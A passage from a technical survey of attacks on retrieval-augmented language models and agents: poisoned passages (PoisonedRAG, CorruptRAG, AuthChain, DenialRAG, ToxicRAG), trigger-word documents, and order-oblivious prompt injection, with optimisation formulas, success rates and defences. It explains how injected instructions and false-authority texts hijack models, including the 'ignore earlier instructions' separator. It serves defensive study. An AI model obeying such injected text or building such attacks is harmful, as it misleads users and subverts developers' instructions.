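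The optimised fragment mattered less here than in the retrieval tests. An older trick, repeating the user's question in front of the instruction, got the email into the top 5 every time in four of the five set-ups. It fell short only when the email was designed to spread itself, at 56% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Ten questions to one mailbox is a small sample, and both models are now old.

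### Fluent documents in a large collection

A jumble of keywords may be enough to make an embedding model rank a passage highly, but a moderator or a simple filter could spot it. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian tries to get the same effect with readable text, starting from the clean passage that ranks first for the target question. An optimiser first changes some of its words to keep the similarity score high, within a limit on perplexity. A language model then adds a sentence that asserts the false answer in the style of the passage. Qian's attack therefore corrupts evidence, whereas Chang and colleagues planted instructions. It also requires white-box access to the retriever, which is more than they assumed.

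Qian's poisoned documents, one per question, reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions from a Natural Questions collection of 361,000 passages and 81.3% of those from MS MARCO. GPT-4 judged that the model's response endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of questions in the first set and 54.8% in the second. The poisoned documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean passages. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of the poisoned documents and 7.3% of the clean ones as suspicious, but with 150 documents of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

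The first stage was essential. When Qian skipped it and just added the false sentence to the top-ranked clean passage, only 38.2% of the resulting documents stayed in the top ten. One extra sentence on the same subject can push a passage out of the top ten because the score depends on the whole text. A stricter perplexity limit, which requires more fluent text, lowered success in reaching the top ten to 76.3%, while a looser one raised it to 87.9%.

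Qian also tested how the attack holds up as the collection grows, by adding passages sampled from Wikipedia.

| Passages in the collection | Poisoned share | Document in the top ten | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The 0.016% in the last row is the combined share of 3,452 poisoned documents, each aimed at a different question. Only one document matters for any one question, and it makes up about 0.000005% of the corpus. Qian measured the success rate in that row on a sample of 1,500 of the 3,452 questions, so it is uncertain by about 2 points either way. The collection consists of the original 361,000 passages plus Wikipedia passages sampled by category, and Qian says that it doesn't replicate the standard test on the full Wikipedia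 collection. Success depends on how well the clean passages match each question, so a collection put together differently could give a different figure, and the table is better evidence for the trend than for the exact rate at 21 million.

That trend is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that collection size made no difference. They compared collections on different subjects, where the quality of the clean passages varied for many reasons besides size. Qian kept the questions fixed and added passages, which can't lower *c*ₖ. False answers also declined faster than retrieval did. Qian suggests that the honest passages beside the poison dilute its influence.

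### A document that waits for one word

Chang et al. and Qian design each document to target a known question. Chaudhari et al.'s Phantom attack instead targets a word or name, such as Netflix or LeBron James. The attacker wants the retriever to select the document only for queries that contain that word or name.

To get this effect, the attacker compares pairs of queries that are identical except that one has the chosen word added. He looks for a text *T* that makes this average as large as possible:

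mean over queries *q* of [ Sim(*E*(*T*), *E*(*q* + word)) − Sim(*E*(*T*), *E*(*q*)) ]

The subtraction makes the document selective. A text that scored well on everything would gain nothing, because the two terms would cancel. Simply repeating the chosen word many times doesn't work either. In a test, a document built that way never reached the top *k*.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack on MS MARCO with white-box access to the retriever, using 25 real queries for each trigger word and retrieving 5 passages per query. The retriever missed the malicious document in 0% of the queries for Spotify, 2.7% for Netflix, 4.0% for LeBron James and 10.7% for Xbox. The researchers then tried NVIDIA's ChatRTX without knowing its retriever, using a document tuned on a public retriever. The document ranked first in the Xbox example they show. They demonstrated this on only a couple of words, so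 we can't infer how often such a transfer would work.

An operator who tests the assistant with ordinary questions will probably never see the document, because it appears in the results only when someone mentions the right name.

### Rerankers, larger *k* and rewritten queries

In all three attacks, the attacker tunes a text against an embedding model, which turns the question and the passage into vectors separately. A re-ranker (here a *cross-encoder*) processes the two together, so a text tuned for the vectors may rank lower. *Hybrid retrieval* adds a second score based on the words the question and passage share. Qian tested both on the smaller collection, against an ordinary attacker and an adaptive one who also tunes the text to the added steps.

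| Selection | Attacker | Document in the top ten | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | Ordinary | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | Ordinary | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Embeddings, then re-ranker | Ordinary | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Embeddings, then re-ranker | Adaptive | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid, then re-ranker | Ordinary | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid, then re-ranker | Adaptive | 71.6% | 44.1% |

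These steps help, but two thirds of the documents still got through the strongest combination, and the adaptive attacker recovered part of the loss. The small re-ranker in the table adds about 120 milliseconds per query. Two larger ones cut the ordinary attacker's success rate to between 68% and 69% without hybrid retrieval, but Qian didn't test them against an adaptive attacker. Chang and colleagues tested neither re-rankers nor hybrid retrieval, so we don't know how well their keyword fragments would get past them, though a cross-encoder might well give a low score to ten loose keywords followed by an unrelated instruction.

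A larger *k* makes poisoned passages more likely to be retrieved, but it also gives a single poisoned passage more honest text to compete with. Retrieval gets easier because the threshold falls from, say, *c*₅ to *c*₁₀. Qian's documents were in the top 5 for 76.8% of questions and in the top 10 for 84.6%. Phantom's passage missed the top 3 for 16.0% of Xbox queries and the top 10 for 6.7%. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests with the smallest model, the overall success rate for Xbox was 66.7% at *k* = 3, 88.0% at *k* = 5 and 70.7% at *k* = 10. The rate also rose and then fell for LeBron James, but it barely changed for Amazon. These tests used too few queries per word to justify recommending a value of *k*.

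Many systems also reword the user's question before they search. An operator can do this deliberately, hoping that a passage tuned to one wording will miss another. Chang and colleagues had a small model reword each question in five ways. In most collections, retrieval of the malicious document fell by less than 10 points and stayed above 90%. The exceptions were the COVID collection, at around 44%, and MS MARCO, at 67.9%, down from only 69.8%. When the attacker prepared for several wordings at once, retrieval returned to its original level or higher in every collection.

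Agents rewrite users' questions before searching, though not as a deliberate defence. In one of Chang and colleagues' logs, a question about the number and types of daily deal discrepancies became a search for "deal discrepancies report". This rewriting is probably why repeating the user's full question sometimes failed in the Enron tests, while the ten-token fragment still worked nearly every time.

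Hu and colleagues found that a slight rewording can halve an attack's effectiveness. Attacks differ in how closely they depend on the wording, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding above. In Qian's results, which fall in between, about a third of the successful attacks failed on at least one of three rewordings of the question. Qian attributed 43.5% of a sample of 200 such failures to a change in what the system retrieved. In most of the others, the model hedged its answer or the honest passages outweighed the poisoned text.

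## Corrupted evidence: false passages and reviews

Corrupted evidence misleads a model that is following the developer's instruction to answer from the retrieved passages. For example, if a company grants 20 weeks of parental leave and an attacker's passage gives the figure as 12, the model may reply "12 weeks". But the prompt usually contains genuine passages too, and the model may have learned the right answer in training, so the attacker needs a text that overrides both.

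### PoisonedRAG: five false texts per question

Zou and colleagues start from two conditions that a malicious text has to meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the text gets into the top *k*. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the attacker's answer when this text is its only context. They reasoned that a text which convinces the model on its own is more likely to convince it alongside others. Each text *P* has one part for each condition:

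*P* = *S* ∥ *I*

*I* is a false statement of about 30 words, and *S* raises the similarity score. In the black-box version, *S* is the target question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker optimises *S* against the retriever. GPT-4 wrote the false statements and needed fewer than three attempts on average to produce one that met the generation condition.

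Zou and colleagues also tested the question and the false statement separately. The retriever always selected passages containing only the question, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 2% to 6% of questions. The false statement alone succeeded for 69% of questions from Natural Questions and 57% from MS MARCO, because the retriever often missed it on both datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false statement alone succeeded every time, so adding the question could not raise the success rate.

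The main experiment used 100 questions from each of these datasets, five malicious texts per question, and *k* = 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The lowest success rate for any of the eight models was 88%. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The attack did just as well on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved a malicious text for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed.

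In these tests, nearly every passage the model read was false, so Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five passages were poisoned. The table shows the black-box results.

| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack succeeds about half as often when the attacker has one passage instead of five, but still far more often than it would if the model took a majority vote. One reason may be that few of the honest passages address the question, as the count by Zhang and colleagues suggests. A longer context gave limited protection, and the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions when 5 of 50 passages were poisoned.

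Other defences had modest effects. Rewording the question before the search cut the attack's success rate to 87%, 93% and 79% on the three datasets. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each text differently. Self-RAG and CRAG, more elaborate designs that assess the passages they retrieve, left the success rate at 73% to 87%. They mainly check for relevance, and a false passage about the question is relevant. An agent that ran its own searches was harder to mislead, with attacks succeeding 52% to 72% of the time.

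The automatic scoring makes these rates slightly too high. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the response. One GPT-4 response counted even though it said that John Williams wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When people judged the responses instead, the black-box rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

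Some attacks failed because their texts mentioned the correct answer. One text meant to rename the acetate ion also included its usual name, and GPT-3.5 answered with the usual name. Several later attacks nevertheless mention the correct answer deliberately.

### CorruptRAG: the true answer as old news

In CorruptRAG, the attacker inserts a passage claiming that the correct answer comes from outdated sources and that the latest data confirm a different one. In the parental leave example, the model would read four passages that give 20 weeks and one that describes 20 weeks as the old figure. The four passages don't refute this claim, because outdated sources would also give 20 weeks, so adding more of them does little to weaken it.

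The results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues planted one text per question and found that the attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 5 passages as when it retrieved 30. They also tested a defence that expands the context with correct information. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. The paper's discussion gives 1% instead of 14%, without naming a dataset.

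The attack has two versions. One uses fixed wording. In the other, a language model rewrites that wording as connected prose so that the lie can also affect related questions. Across three datasets and four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the two versions succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions, while a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded for 52% to 83%.

The order of the claims affected the result. When the fixed version asserted the false answer before discrediting the true one, success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 88%. Deleting single words such as "outdated" or "latest" made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on any one of them.

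Zhang and colleagues also applied a defence that tells the model not to follow commands in the passages. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary injected command from 78% to 63%. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed at 94% because it contains no command for the model to ignore.

### AuthChain: linked evidence and a claimed authority

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack designed for questions that link several facts. In its example, the correct answer is Kosovo, and the attacker wants the model to answer Nagorno-Karabakh. Swapping the names in an accurate document fails because the other passages repeat "Kosovo" and the model also learned that answer in training.

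AuthChain's document gives one connected account that covers every entity and relation in the question. Genuine passages often each contain only part of the answer, so the false document looks the most complete. It also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and adds a recent date.

The tests used one document per question, *k* = 5, and six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Average success was 87.0% on HotpotQA (compared with 59.5% for a single PoisonedRAG text), 81.5% on MS MARCO (compared with 44.8%) and 77.8% on Natural Questions (compared with 56.2%).

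When tested separately on Natural Questions, the linked account and the claimed authority had similar success rates, at 62% and 55%. But the retriever selected the linked account for 93% of the questions and the authority text for only 65%. Assuming a text can succeed only when it's retrieved, the authority text succeeded about 85% of the time once retrieved, and the linked account about 67%. On MS MARCO, the same calculation gives 85% and 64%. So the linked account seems to help mainly with retrieval, and the authority claim mainly with getting the model to accept the false text.

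Two defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, cut AuthChain's success by roughly half or more. InstructRAG, which makes the model work out which passages support an answer before giving one, left the attack's average success between 39% and 46% on the three datasets. AstuteRAG, which makes the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, left it between 29% and 41%. A few rounds of related conversation before the question also helped. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer for 61% of questions after such a conversation, and for 90% without one. The paper suggests this was because the conversation contained some support for the correct answer.

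### DenialRAG: naming the truth and explaining it away

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains by naming the correct answer and denying it. Their DenialRAG passage states the false answer, includes the main terms of the question, gives a reason why sources with the true answer are supposedly wrong, and ends with a claim about official records. In one example, the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes and the attacker wants the answer 24. The passage claims that the count of 23 treats a two-part finale as one episode.

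This attack presents the true answer as never having been right, whereas CorruptRAG presents it as outdated. Both give the model an explanation for why the passages disagree.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage made it effective by removing or changing one part at a time and running each version on four models and three datasets. The full passage succeeded for 75% of questions on average. The rate fell to 58% without any denial, and to 71% when a single sentence of denial replaced the full explanation. It was 67% when the denial didn't name the true answer and 63% when the denial came at the end of the passage. Models evidently respond to an explicit rejection of the answer they would otherwise have given, particularly when it comes early.

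They also compared DenialRAG with the earlier attacks on eight models, using one document per question and *k* = 5. The success rates in the table are averaged over the three datasets, and those for CorruptRAG are for its rewritten version.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
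| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

The newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG about as well as it resisted a plain false statement, but it accepted CorruptRAG's supposed updates nearly twice as often. This may be because a model's training data can provide evidence against a claim that a fact was always wrong, but not against a claim that the fact changed after the data ends. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the four texts differ in much more than their claims about time.

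Zhurekbay and colleagues measured much lower success rates on GPT-4o than earlier papers did. For the rewritten CorruptRAG text, they got 36% to 57%, compared with the 85% to 89% that Zhang and colleagues reported. For AuthChain, they got 38% to 67%, compared with 81% to 88% earlier. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which removes some easy targets, but this probably explains only a few percentage points of the difference. Differences in prompts, model versions and target answers may explain the rest. No single rate in this literature can be taken as the risk to a particular system.

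The scoring problem from PoisonedRAG also applies here, possibly more strongly. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains the false answer. Their passages name both the true and false answers, so a careful model that reports the disagreement and sides with the true answer would still be scored as a successful attack.

### ToxicRAG: an invented change with many endorsements

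*ToxicRAG* combines features of CorruptRAG and AuthChain. Its false passage acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it obsolete, and claims that several institutions now endorse the new answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The passage says that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected an old error in the cast list, and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

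The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO across four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It beat every other attack tested in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, by up to 11 percentage points, and tied in the twelfth.

That advantage is uncertain because each rate comes from a single run, and the runs for different attacks may have used different questions. The paper also reports a second run of ToxicRAG on Llama 3 8B with nominally the same settings, in which success on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. This 17-point difference is larger than any reported lead over other attacks.

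The searches were also easier than in the other studies, because the Natural Questions index held between 115 and 127 clean passages, instead of the dataset's 2.7 million, and the HotpotQA index held 200. The researchers tested no defences. Varying the number of supposed authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference, so adding names doesn't seem to make the text more persuasive.

### What tips a conflict between passages

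All these texts mix several means of persuasion, so we can't work out from their overall success rates how much each one contributes. *One Shot Dominance* tests claimed authority in a more controlled experiment. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, so the attacker had to overcome the model's own knowledge. One set of false documents consisted of honest documents with the correct answer changed. A second set added authority claims to these false documents. The researchers then raised the proportion of correct documents in the mix.

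| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5, plain / with authority | GPT-4, plain / with authority | GPT-4o, plain / with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.6% / 71.7% | 41.1% / 55.4% | 17.9% / 55.5% |
| Two thirds | 14.5% / 52.1% | 16.2% / 40.2% | 7.6% / 43.5% |
| Three quarters | 7.6% / 47.0% | 16.8% / 42.9% | 2.5% / 46.1% |

When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for only 2.5% of questions if the lie was stated plainly, but for 46.1% if it came with an authority claim. The rate with an authority claim didn't fall when the share of correct documents rose from two thirds to three quarters. So a majority of correct documents protects much better against a lie that merely contradicts them than against one that includes a reason to discount them.

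The authority claims in this experiment came with recent dates, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the supposed institution and how much from the supposed recency. No experiment described here varies the date alone. The best evidence on recency is indirect and comes from CorruptRAG's results on the GPT-5 models.

Repetition can help an attacker as well as a defender, particularly when the false passages look independent, as in Lee and Kim's tests.

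Greater relevance helps honest documents as well as false ones. In another experiment, *One Shot Dominance* rewrote honest documents so that each contained the complete chain of evidence for the correct answer, and mixed them with false ones. With three quarters of the documents false, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.7%, and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 88.2%. An operator can't rewrite the web, but a company can edit its own documents, for example by stating its full parental leave policy in one place in the handbook.

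### When the model knows better, or can check

A model's own knowledge can also provide evidence against the attacker, but it protects some models much better than others. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran all four attacks in the earlier table against AstuteRAG. With GPT-5.2, no attack succeeded for more than 12% of questions on any dataset. DenialRAG succeeded for 75% to 86% of questions with Mistral-7B and 60% to 68% with GPT-5-mini. Mistral-7B probably knows fewer of the answers, but a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the GPT-5-mini result, since InstructRAG cut DenialRAG's success rate on that model to between 18% and 24%.

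These questions cover public facts about films, places and dates. A model has no knowledge of one particular company's parental leave, so comparing a passage with the model's memory can't expose a false figure about it.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied this limit with agents that look for weaknesses in software. These agents retrieve write-ups, or accounts of how other people found and exploited a weakness, and plan their work around them. Park and colleagues planted write-ups that each contained one central false claim and took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's strategy depended on the false claim, for example if it dismissed a real weakness or pursued one that didn't exist.

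They sorted the claims by the evidence that could refute them, a classification they call the *Verification Boundary*. An agent can check some claims against files available to it, such as the program's source code. It can reject others only if its training has taught it enough. For the rest, the agent cannot observe the refuting evidence, which may lie, for instance, in the behaviour of an external component.

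In one exercise, the agent retrieved a false write-up, found that the source code contradicted it and rejected it. In another, the false claim concerned an external component, nothing in the exercise contradicted it, and the agent adopted it. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both accepted others. A better model can therefore reject more false claims when doing so depends on knowledge, but claims that can't be checked against the available evidence remain a problem.

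Park and colleagues also withheld the correct write-ups in some tests, to imitate a newly discovered weakness that few people have written about. Claude then adopted the false claim in all 5 of its exercises, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in all 9 of theirs. This result was likely because the false passages did not have to compete with correct ones, as they did in the other attacks. But the same thing can happen in practice, since an attacker who writes about a new subject early may face no correct write-ups. Telling the agent to verify claims and retrieving from several sources both helped, but less so when better evidence was scarce.

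### Opinions and recommendations

Most of these experiments used questions with one correct answer. Zou and colleagues list biased product recommendations among the attacker's possible goals, but they tested closed questions because a program can score them. Their closest test to a matter of judgement was fact verification, in which the model decides whether the passages support a claim, refute it or leave it open. Five false texts produced the attacker's verdict for 97% of claims in the black-box version. *One Shot Dominance* also leaves open-ended questions to later work. Wang and colleagues used product reviews, but their poisoned review contained an instruction to the model, so their results don't measure the effect of false information in a review.

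We therefore have to infer the effect of a false review mostly from these results. Reviews don't conflict the way factual passages do. "Boils fast" and "the handle melted" can both be true, perhaps of different units of the same kettle. The model doesn't have to choose between them and may mention the complaint without changing its overall verdict. A shopper who reads about the handle may still buy a different kettle, and a test that only checks whether the summary has turned negative would miss this.

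The persuasion techniques used in the factual attacks may also work in reviews. A reviewer could claim that the manufacturer recently changed the handle, which would make the 99 older reviews seem to describe a different product. The reviewer could also claim to repair kettles for a living. If models treat reviews as they treat passages, the recency claim would be more dangerous because it could lead the model to disregard the other reviews.

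A recommendation is easier to change than a summary because it has to pick a winner, and the rival needs far less influence to reverse a near tie than to make a well-liked kettle look bad. Suppose the kettle's 99 honest reviews average 4.50 stars and a competing kettle's reviews average 4.48. One added one-star review lowers the kettle's average to 4.465, which puts the competitor ahead. A language model doesn't compute averages when it reads reviews, but the same logic holds for any close comparison.

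Under Park and colleagues' classification, the summariser cannot check a claim about one customer's kettle. No file in the prompt shows whether the handle melted, and the model could not have learned this from training. The model might be able to find out from the shop's returns and warranty claims, if the shop gives it access to them.

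## Adversarial instructions inside a segment

With an adversarial instruction, the rival can try to do more than make a false claim about the handle. If the model follows the instruction, the summary leaves out all 99 honest reviews. But the rival doesn't know where the instruction will appear among the hundred reviews, and it has to work from there.

### The injected task

Wang and colleagues write the target task and the injected task in the same form, as an instruction, some data and the response that counts as doing the task:

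target task = (*s*ᵗ, *x*ᵗ, *r*ᵗ)

injected task = (*s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ, *r*ᵉ)

The developer's instruction *s*ᵗ and the joined segments *x*ᵗ are the *s* and *x* of the earlier formulas. In his segment, the attacker writes an instruction *s*ᵉ followed by data *x*ᵉ, which together form the *injected prompt* *p*ᵉ. For example, if he hides a text message in a kettle review and asks whether it is spam, *s*ᵉ is the question, *x*ᵉ is the text message and *r*ᵉ, the desired response, is "spam". The main review tests used a simpler injected prompt, an order to print "The product is useless!", where that sentence is both the data and the desired response.

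Adding the poisoned segment turns the clean data *x*ᵗ into contaminated data *x*ᶜ. The attack succeeds if

*f*(*s*ᵗ, *x*ᶜ) ≃ *r*ᵉ

where ≃ means that the two sides match in words or in meaning. Corrupted evidence has no *s*ᵉ.

### Why a good attack on one document fails among many

Most early attacks assumed that all the data came from a single source under the attacker's control, such as a web page that a user wants summarised. The attacker could then put his order at the very end:

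*x*ᶜ = *x*ᵗ ∥ *z* ∥ *p*ᵉ

Here *z* is a separator, a short text meant to make the model treat the original task as finished. In a well-known handwritten version called the Combined Attack, the separator contains a statement that the task is complete and an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The injected prompt comes last, just before the model's output.

If the rival pastes the same text into review 57, 43 more reviews follow it. These reviews look exactly like material for the original task, and the separator does not account for them because its author expected nothing to come after the pasted text.

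Two later attacks were designed for prompts with several segments, but neither fully solves this problem. Neural Exec targets retrieval systems, and JudgeDeceiver targets models that pick the best of several candidate answers. In the versions adapted by Wang and colleagues, Neural Exec tunes its text in one fixed arrangement of segments, while JudgeDeceiver moves the poisoned segment but keeps the others in the same order.

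### The order-oblivious loss

In ObliInjection, the attacker looks for a text that works on average over all arrangements of his imitation prompts, which consist of stand-in segments and a guessed instruction. Call his segment *v*. The *order-oblivious loss* of *v* (with letters changed to fit the formulas above) is

L(*v*) = E_{*A*, π} [ ℓ( *f*(*ŝ*, π(*A* ∪ {*v*})), *r*ᵉ ) ]

- *ŝ* is the attacker's guess at the developer's instruction.
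- *A* is a random subset of the stand-in segments.
- π(*A* ∪ {*v*}) is the data that results from adding *v* to that subset and joining everything in a random order.
- ℓ is the cross-entropy, a number that is small when the model is likely to give the response *r*ᵉ to this prompt.
- E is the average over many random subsets and orders.

The cross-entropy adds up the surprise at each token of the attacker's response. If the response has *N* tokens,

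ℓ = − Σ log P( *r*ⱼᵉ | the prompt and the first *j* − 1 tokens of *r*ᵉ ), summed over *j* = 1 to *N*

Suppose the response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. If the first probability were 0.1, the loss would be about 2.63.

The averaging favours texts whose effect doesn't depend on their position. In a prompt with ten segments, a text whose loss is 0.1 in last place and 4 anywhere else has an average loss of 3.61. A text with a loss of 0.5 in every position does worse in last place but has a much lower average, so the search selects it over the first.

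The search starts from arbitrary text and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token changes would lower the loss. It keeps a small pool of the best candidates and changes them further in each round. Each round samples only a few subsets and orders, so a candidate can look good by luck. The search therefore averages each candidate's loss over all the rounds it has survived. Finally, the attacker tries the remaining candidates on fresh stand-in segments and keeps the one that succeeds most often.

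In the main experiments, the injected prompt stayed fixed and the search changed only the text before and after it. The text before it serves the same purpose as the old separator, and the text after it must cancel the effect of the segments that follow. When the search could change every word of the segment, average success on the reviews fell from 99.0% to 80.2%, probably because the search had more text to find.

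### Results with one poisoned segment

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon reviews, news articles and questions from HotpotQA, with one poisoned segment in each prompt. The injected response was that the news is fake for the articles, and that the answer is unknown for the questions. They sampled 50 random orders of the segments for each target task. The table gives success rates averaged over seven open-weight models. Its fourth and fifth rows are for weakened versions of ObliInjection. One keeps the segments in a single fixed order during the search, and the other uses an ordinary search instead of the new one.

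| Attack | Reviews (100 segments) | News (6 segments) | Questions (10 segments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack (handwritten) | 5.9% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 36.5% | 20.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| ObliInjection, one fixed order | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| ObliInjection, ordinary search | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| ObliInjection | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The lowest rate for any single model was 93.8%, for Mistral-7B on the news articles. The handwritten attack never worked against four of the seven models on the reviews.

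Position can't fully explain why the older attacks did badly. A random order puts the poisoned segment last in about 1% of the review prompts, 17% of the news prompts and 10% of the question prompts. The handwritten attack succeeded more often than that on all three datasets, so it must sometimes have worked from an earlier position. The fourth row gives stronger evidence, because a segment tuned in one fixed order still succeeded in about nine trials out of ten when the order changed. The better search raised the average more than tuning on random orders did, although the attack is named for working in any order. Random orders did matter a lot for particular models. On the news articles, success against Qwen-2.5-7B was 40.4% with the fixed order and 99.6% with the full attack.

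The rival also needs to know little about the kettle. Wang and colleagues used each poisoned segment against ten target tasks at once, and when they pasted the same segments into the other 90 tasks of each dataset, average success was still between 96.1% and 97.6%. A rival could therefore use one text to attack the summaries of many products. The attack worked even though the stand-in reviews differed clearly from the real ones in length and content, and each imitation prompt contained 10 segments instead of 100. The guessed instruction mattered more. When it was short and lacked detail, success on the reviews fell to between 79.8% and 97.0%, depending on the model.

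For most of the models, preparing a segment took less than four hours on one graphics processor of a kind many universities own or rent.

#### Closed models

A segment tuned only on open models succeeded against GPT-4o in 24.0% of trials when the attacker used five models, and in at most 3% with four or fewer.

The attacker got better results by using OpenAI's API for GPT-4o, which returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position in a response. He could use these to estimate the loss on GPT-4o itself. This raised the success rate to 95.2% but took about 120,000 queries. The resulting segments also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3% of trials.

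The rival would send those queries to OpenAI, so the shop would see nothing unusual before his review arrived. The model's provider could withhold the probabilities, which would presumably return an attacker to near the lower figure unless he found another way to measure his progress.

#### How far the results carry

The search doesn't require *v* to be readable, so an optimised segment may contain strings that no customer would write, and a moderator who sees them may delete the segment. Wang and colleagues got adapted segments past two automatic detectors, but we can't infer from this what a human moderator would do.

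The models are also old, and six of the seven open ones have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash is near the current frontier. A rate of 99% may therefore not hold for a model released in late 2026.

The scoring is a smaller problem. A trial counted as a success if the response contained the word "useless", "fake" or "unknown", so a fair summary that quoted one customer's word "useless" would also have counted. But when the researchers read the review responses that contained the word, 93.1% were exactly the attacker's sentence and the rest differed only in formatting. A further test used five other kinds of injected task, such as spam detection, and required an exact match. Average success was still 94.2% to 97.7%.

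### Training models to ignore orders in data

Two well-known defences fine-tune the model to follow only the developer's instruction. *StruQ* puts the instruction and the data into separate, marked fields, removes any imitation of the markers from the data, and trains the model to obey only the instruction field. *SecAlign* trains the model on pairs of responses to the same poisoned prompt, teaching it to prefer the response that does the target task over the one that does the injected task.

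StruQ and SecAlign both work well against simple attacks. In *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026), the Combined Attack succeeded at most 18.1% of the time against StruQ and 12.2% against SecAlign. But on the review data, ObliInjection succeeded in 99.4% of trials against the undefended Llama-3-8B, 77.9% against the StruQ version and 63.8% against the SecAlign version.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair SecAlign by training it further on 5,000 examples, half of which had a poisoned review among ten clean ones. The attack's success rate fell to 53.3% when the attacker used the same settings as in training, but rose back to 81.0% when the attacker's search could change the whole segment. That version of the attack succeeds 94.6% of the time on the undefended model, so SecAlign and the extra training together reduced its success rate by only 13.6 points. The model seems to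 have learned to resist one style of attack more than injected instructions in general.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers from three universities used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. On attacks that neither copy had seen, the worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 for the copy trained on more attacks and 11 out of 40 for the other. The numbers are small and the tasks were chosen because they were easy to attack, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in different wordings.

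They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. After this, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the weak spots.

A simpler defense is to label each segment, for example by putting "Review 57 says:" before the rival's text. ObliInjection succeeded in 96.3% of trials despite such labels.

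### False rules for the same task

Liu and colleagues describe an attack that these defences aren't designed to stop. In *reasoning hijacking*, the attacker leaves the developer's task unchanged but supplies a false rule for carrying it out. In their spam-filter example, the attacker's email claims that only emails with active links now count as spam, rather than telling the model to mark it as safe. The email has no links, so a model that accepts the rule classifies it as harmless.

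They require that the developer's instruction stay the same, that no text in the data directly demand a particular answer or another task, and that the final answer differ from the one the model gives without the attack. To find suitable rules, they had one language model list common reasons for each answer and look for reasons that happened not to apply to the item. The added text presents these reasons as official criteria, followed by reasoning that leads to the wrong answer.

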